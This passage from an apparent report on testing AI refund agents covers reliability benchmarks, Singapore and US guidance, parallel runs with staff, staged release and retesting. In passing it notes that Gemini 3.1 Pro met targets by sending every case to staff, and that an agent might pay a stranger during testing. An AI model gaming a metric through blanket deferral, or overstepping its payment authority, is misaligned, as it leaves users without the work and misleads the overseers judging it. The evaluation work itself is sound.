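*ReliabilityBench*, published in January 2026, comes closest to steps 4 to 6 of the protocol. It measures reliability while varying the number of repeated runs, the wording of tasks and how often tools fail, to show their combined effect. But it ran each task only twice per condition, and its models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are old. It reports that single runs overestimate reliability by 20% to 40%, but in its results by task type, the largest drop from one run to two is from 87.5% to 75.0%.

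*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes the ProofAgent Index, which also assesses whether the company is prepared. Its governance score, for example, covers who owns the agent, who approved it and how to shut it down. The index is the geometric mean of four scores from 0 to 100, so a single low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average.

Even so, an agent with three scores of 95 and a governance score of 40 would get 77. The index therefore adds hard blocks. A critical safety failure or missing compliance evidence caps the total just below the level needed for release, however good the other scores are. The shop should do the same, so that an agent that pays a stranger during testing is not released, whatever its success rate.

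The evidence that the index predicts failures is weak. Of the twelve configurations, eight failed a later test and four passed, and the index ranked them almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98 out of 1. Bousetouane, who works at the company behind the tool, reports that the behaviour score alone reached only 0.80. That conflicts with the paper's table, where all four configurations that passed had behaviour scores of at least 96 and all eight that failed scored about 52 or less, so behaviour alone separated them perfectly. The other three scores may be useful for other reasons, but they didn't improve the prediction here.

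*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) introduced CLEAR, which stands for cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability. One of its more useful measures is cost per success, the total cost divided by the number of successful tasks. The most accurate of the six agents succeeded on 74.1% of tasks at $5.12 per task, or about $6.90 per success. Another succeeded on 68.7% at $0.31 per task, or about $0.45 per success. The shop would still have to add the cost of fixing mistakes, which can easily exceed a few dollars per refund.

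Articles about CLEAR may cite a drop from 60% success in one run to 25% over eight. The paper's abstract presents this drop as a finding of the paper, but its introduction credits it to *τ-bench*, the 2024 customer service test, as does *ReliabilityBench*. In Mehta's own experiment, agents succeeded on 68% to 74% of tasks in one run and 52% to 73% over eight.

The eight-run scores may not be comparable with the single-run scores, because Mehta repeated only 60 of the 300 tasks and those may have been easier. One agent scored 72.8% over eight runs and 70.3% in one, which is impossible on the same tasks. Mehta also measured how well CLEAR agreed with 15 experts' opinions of whether the agents were ready, but nobody deployed the agents. The study therefore doesn't establish its claim that CLEAR predicts success in production better than accuracy does.

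### Official guidance from 2026

Singapore has published the most specific official advice on testing agents among the documents covered here. IMDA's framework, launched in January, recommends testing whether the agent completes the task, whether it follows procedures and asks for approval, whether it calls the right tools in the right order, and how it responds to errors. It also advises companies to test whole workflows, to repeat tests with small variations, and to test agents both individually and together. But its section on testing sets no number of runs and no pass mark.

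IMDA added best practices and case studies to the framework on 20 May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). A companion document, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), draws on tests by more than 30 companies. It is voluntary and covers applications built on language models in general. When the framework was launched, IMDA was working on guidelines specifically for testing agents, as MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reported.

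In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark testing that focuses on what models can do. In a comment, Princeton University urged NIST to add practices for measuring reliability, because capability tests alone give an incomplete picture.

A best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover agent evaluations. It refers readers to a METR protocol, the Princeton study of reliability, and AI 800-2. Official bodies thus agree that agents need their own tests, but a company that wants a pass mark has to set its own.

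### Working beside staff before acting alone

An agent that qualifies on old claims still has to be tested on new ones, and the safest way is to run it in parallel with staff. The agent reads each new claim and records what it would do, but it can't pay anyone or write to customers. A clerk handles the claim as usual, and a program compares the two decisions.

With 1,000 refunds a month, the shop quickly collects many realistic cases. A third person should judge the disagreements, because the clerk won't always be right. If the agent and the clerks disagree on 50 claims, perhaps 30 are the agent's mistakes, 15 are the clerks' and 5 arise because the policy is unclear. The shop also learns its staff's error rate, which it needs to tell whether the agent is an improvement.

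A parallel run can make the agent look better than it is. For example, when the clerk asks the customer whether her card is still open, the agent reads the answer without having to think of the question. In the payments test described earlier, having the customer's facts in advance raised an agent's success rate from 43% to 70%. The agent also makes no payments during a parallel run, so it never has to handle one that times out. Parallel runs therefore complement the tests on the isolated copy, where the agent has to ask its own questions and make its own payments.

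The shop can then release the agent gradually. IMDA suggests initially limiting who uses an agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. The agent might start by drafting refunds for experienced clerks. Next, it might pay refunds of up to $50 on orders with a single card, then up to $150, while the supervisor continues to approve anything higher.

Each stage needs its own evidence, because larger orders more often involve vouchers or two cards. The shop might require 300 checked refunds without a serious mistake before it raises the limit. It should also decide in advance what would send the agent back a stage, such as one payment to the wrong person.

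Complaints are a poor way to find mistakes after release, because a customer who receives $180 instead of $160 has little reason to complain. A clerk should therefore check a random sample of refunds. If the failure rate rises to 5%, checking 50 refunds a month gives a 92% chance of finding at least one mistake in the first month. If it rises to only 1%, the chance is 39%, so a sample this small can easily miss a slow decline.

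Automatic alerts can react faster. IMDA recommends stopping an agent that attempts unauthorised access and alerting staff when it makes too many repeated tool calls. For refunds, the shop could add an alert for any second payment on the same order.

### When to test again

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that evaluation should be a continuing form of control rather than a final checkpoint. A passed test applies only to the combination of model, scaffold, tools, rules and customers tested, and any of these can change. READY, applied here to refunds, sets out how much work each kind of change requires.

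| What changed | What the shop has to do |
|---|---|
| The reliability target, or the cost or quality of review | Choose the threshold again, using the saved runs |
| The definition of a correct refund | Regrade the saved runs if they contain enough detail, otherwise run the agent again |
| The model, the scaffold or a tool | Run the agent again and repeat the qualification |
| The kinds of claims, for example after the shop adds furniture | Draw new cases and repeat the qualification |

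When a company changes its refund policy, it usually needs to run the agent again as well as update the answer keys, because the agent reads the policy and would act differently. If the refund period drops from 30 days to 14, regrading old runs would only show that the agent correctly followed the old rule.

To do any of this, the shop has to record the version of everything it tested. It can try small changes, such as a reworded instruction, on the practice claims first and use unseen claims only for a version it intends to release. Princeton also recommends repeating tests at regular intervals, even if nothing seems to have changed, because performance can decline unnoticed. The shop can keep refilling its sealed set with the new tickets that arrive every week.

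### What testing costs, and how to cheat on it

A full round of tests might take 2,500 runs: 1,000 repeated practice runs, 600 with changed claims, 500 with faults and 400 on unseen claims. At the $0.27 to $5.12 per task in Mehta's study, the runs would cost about $700 to $13,000.

People's time may well cost more. If checking the correct answer takes 15 minutes per claim, 600 different claims take 150 hours. That is almost as much work as a month of 1,000 refunds, which takes a clerk about 167 hours at ten minutes each. The effort is reasonable for an agent that will handle refunds for years. A shop with 50 refunds a month would need about a year and a half to save 150 hours, even if the agent did all the work. Such a shop would probably do better to let the agent write drafts and keep checking every one.

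Once a purchase or a bonus depends on a score, people will look for easy ways to raise it. An agent can meet almost any READY target by sending everything to staff, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, so the shop also needs a limit on the share of refunds that clerks review. If managers then press clerks to review faster, the clerks may approve drafts without reading them, which planted mistakes would also reveal.

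Combined scores are easy to manipulate because someone has to choose the weights. CLEAR lets each company set its own weights, so a vendor can pick ones that favour its product. CLEAR also scales cost between the cheapest and the most expensive agent in the comparison, so adding one very expensive competitor makes the others look cheaper. The shop can avoid both problems by setting a separate threshold for each measure.

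Testing many agents also makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose 16 agents all fall just short of the target and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 56%. The shop should use practice claims to choose an agent, then confirm the choice on claims that no candidate has seen. The vendor shouldn't see those claims either, or it could adjust the agent to them.
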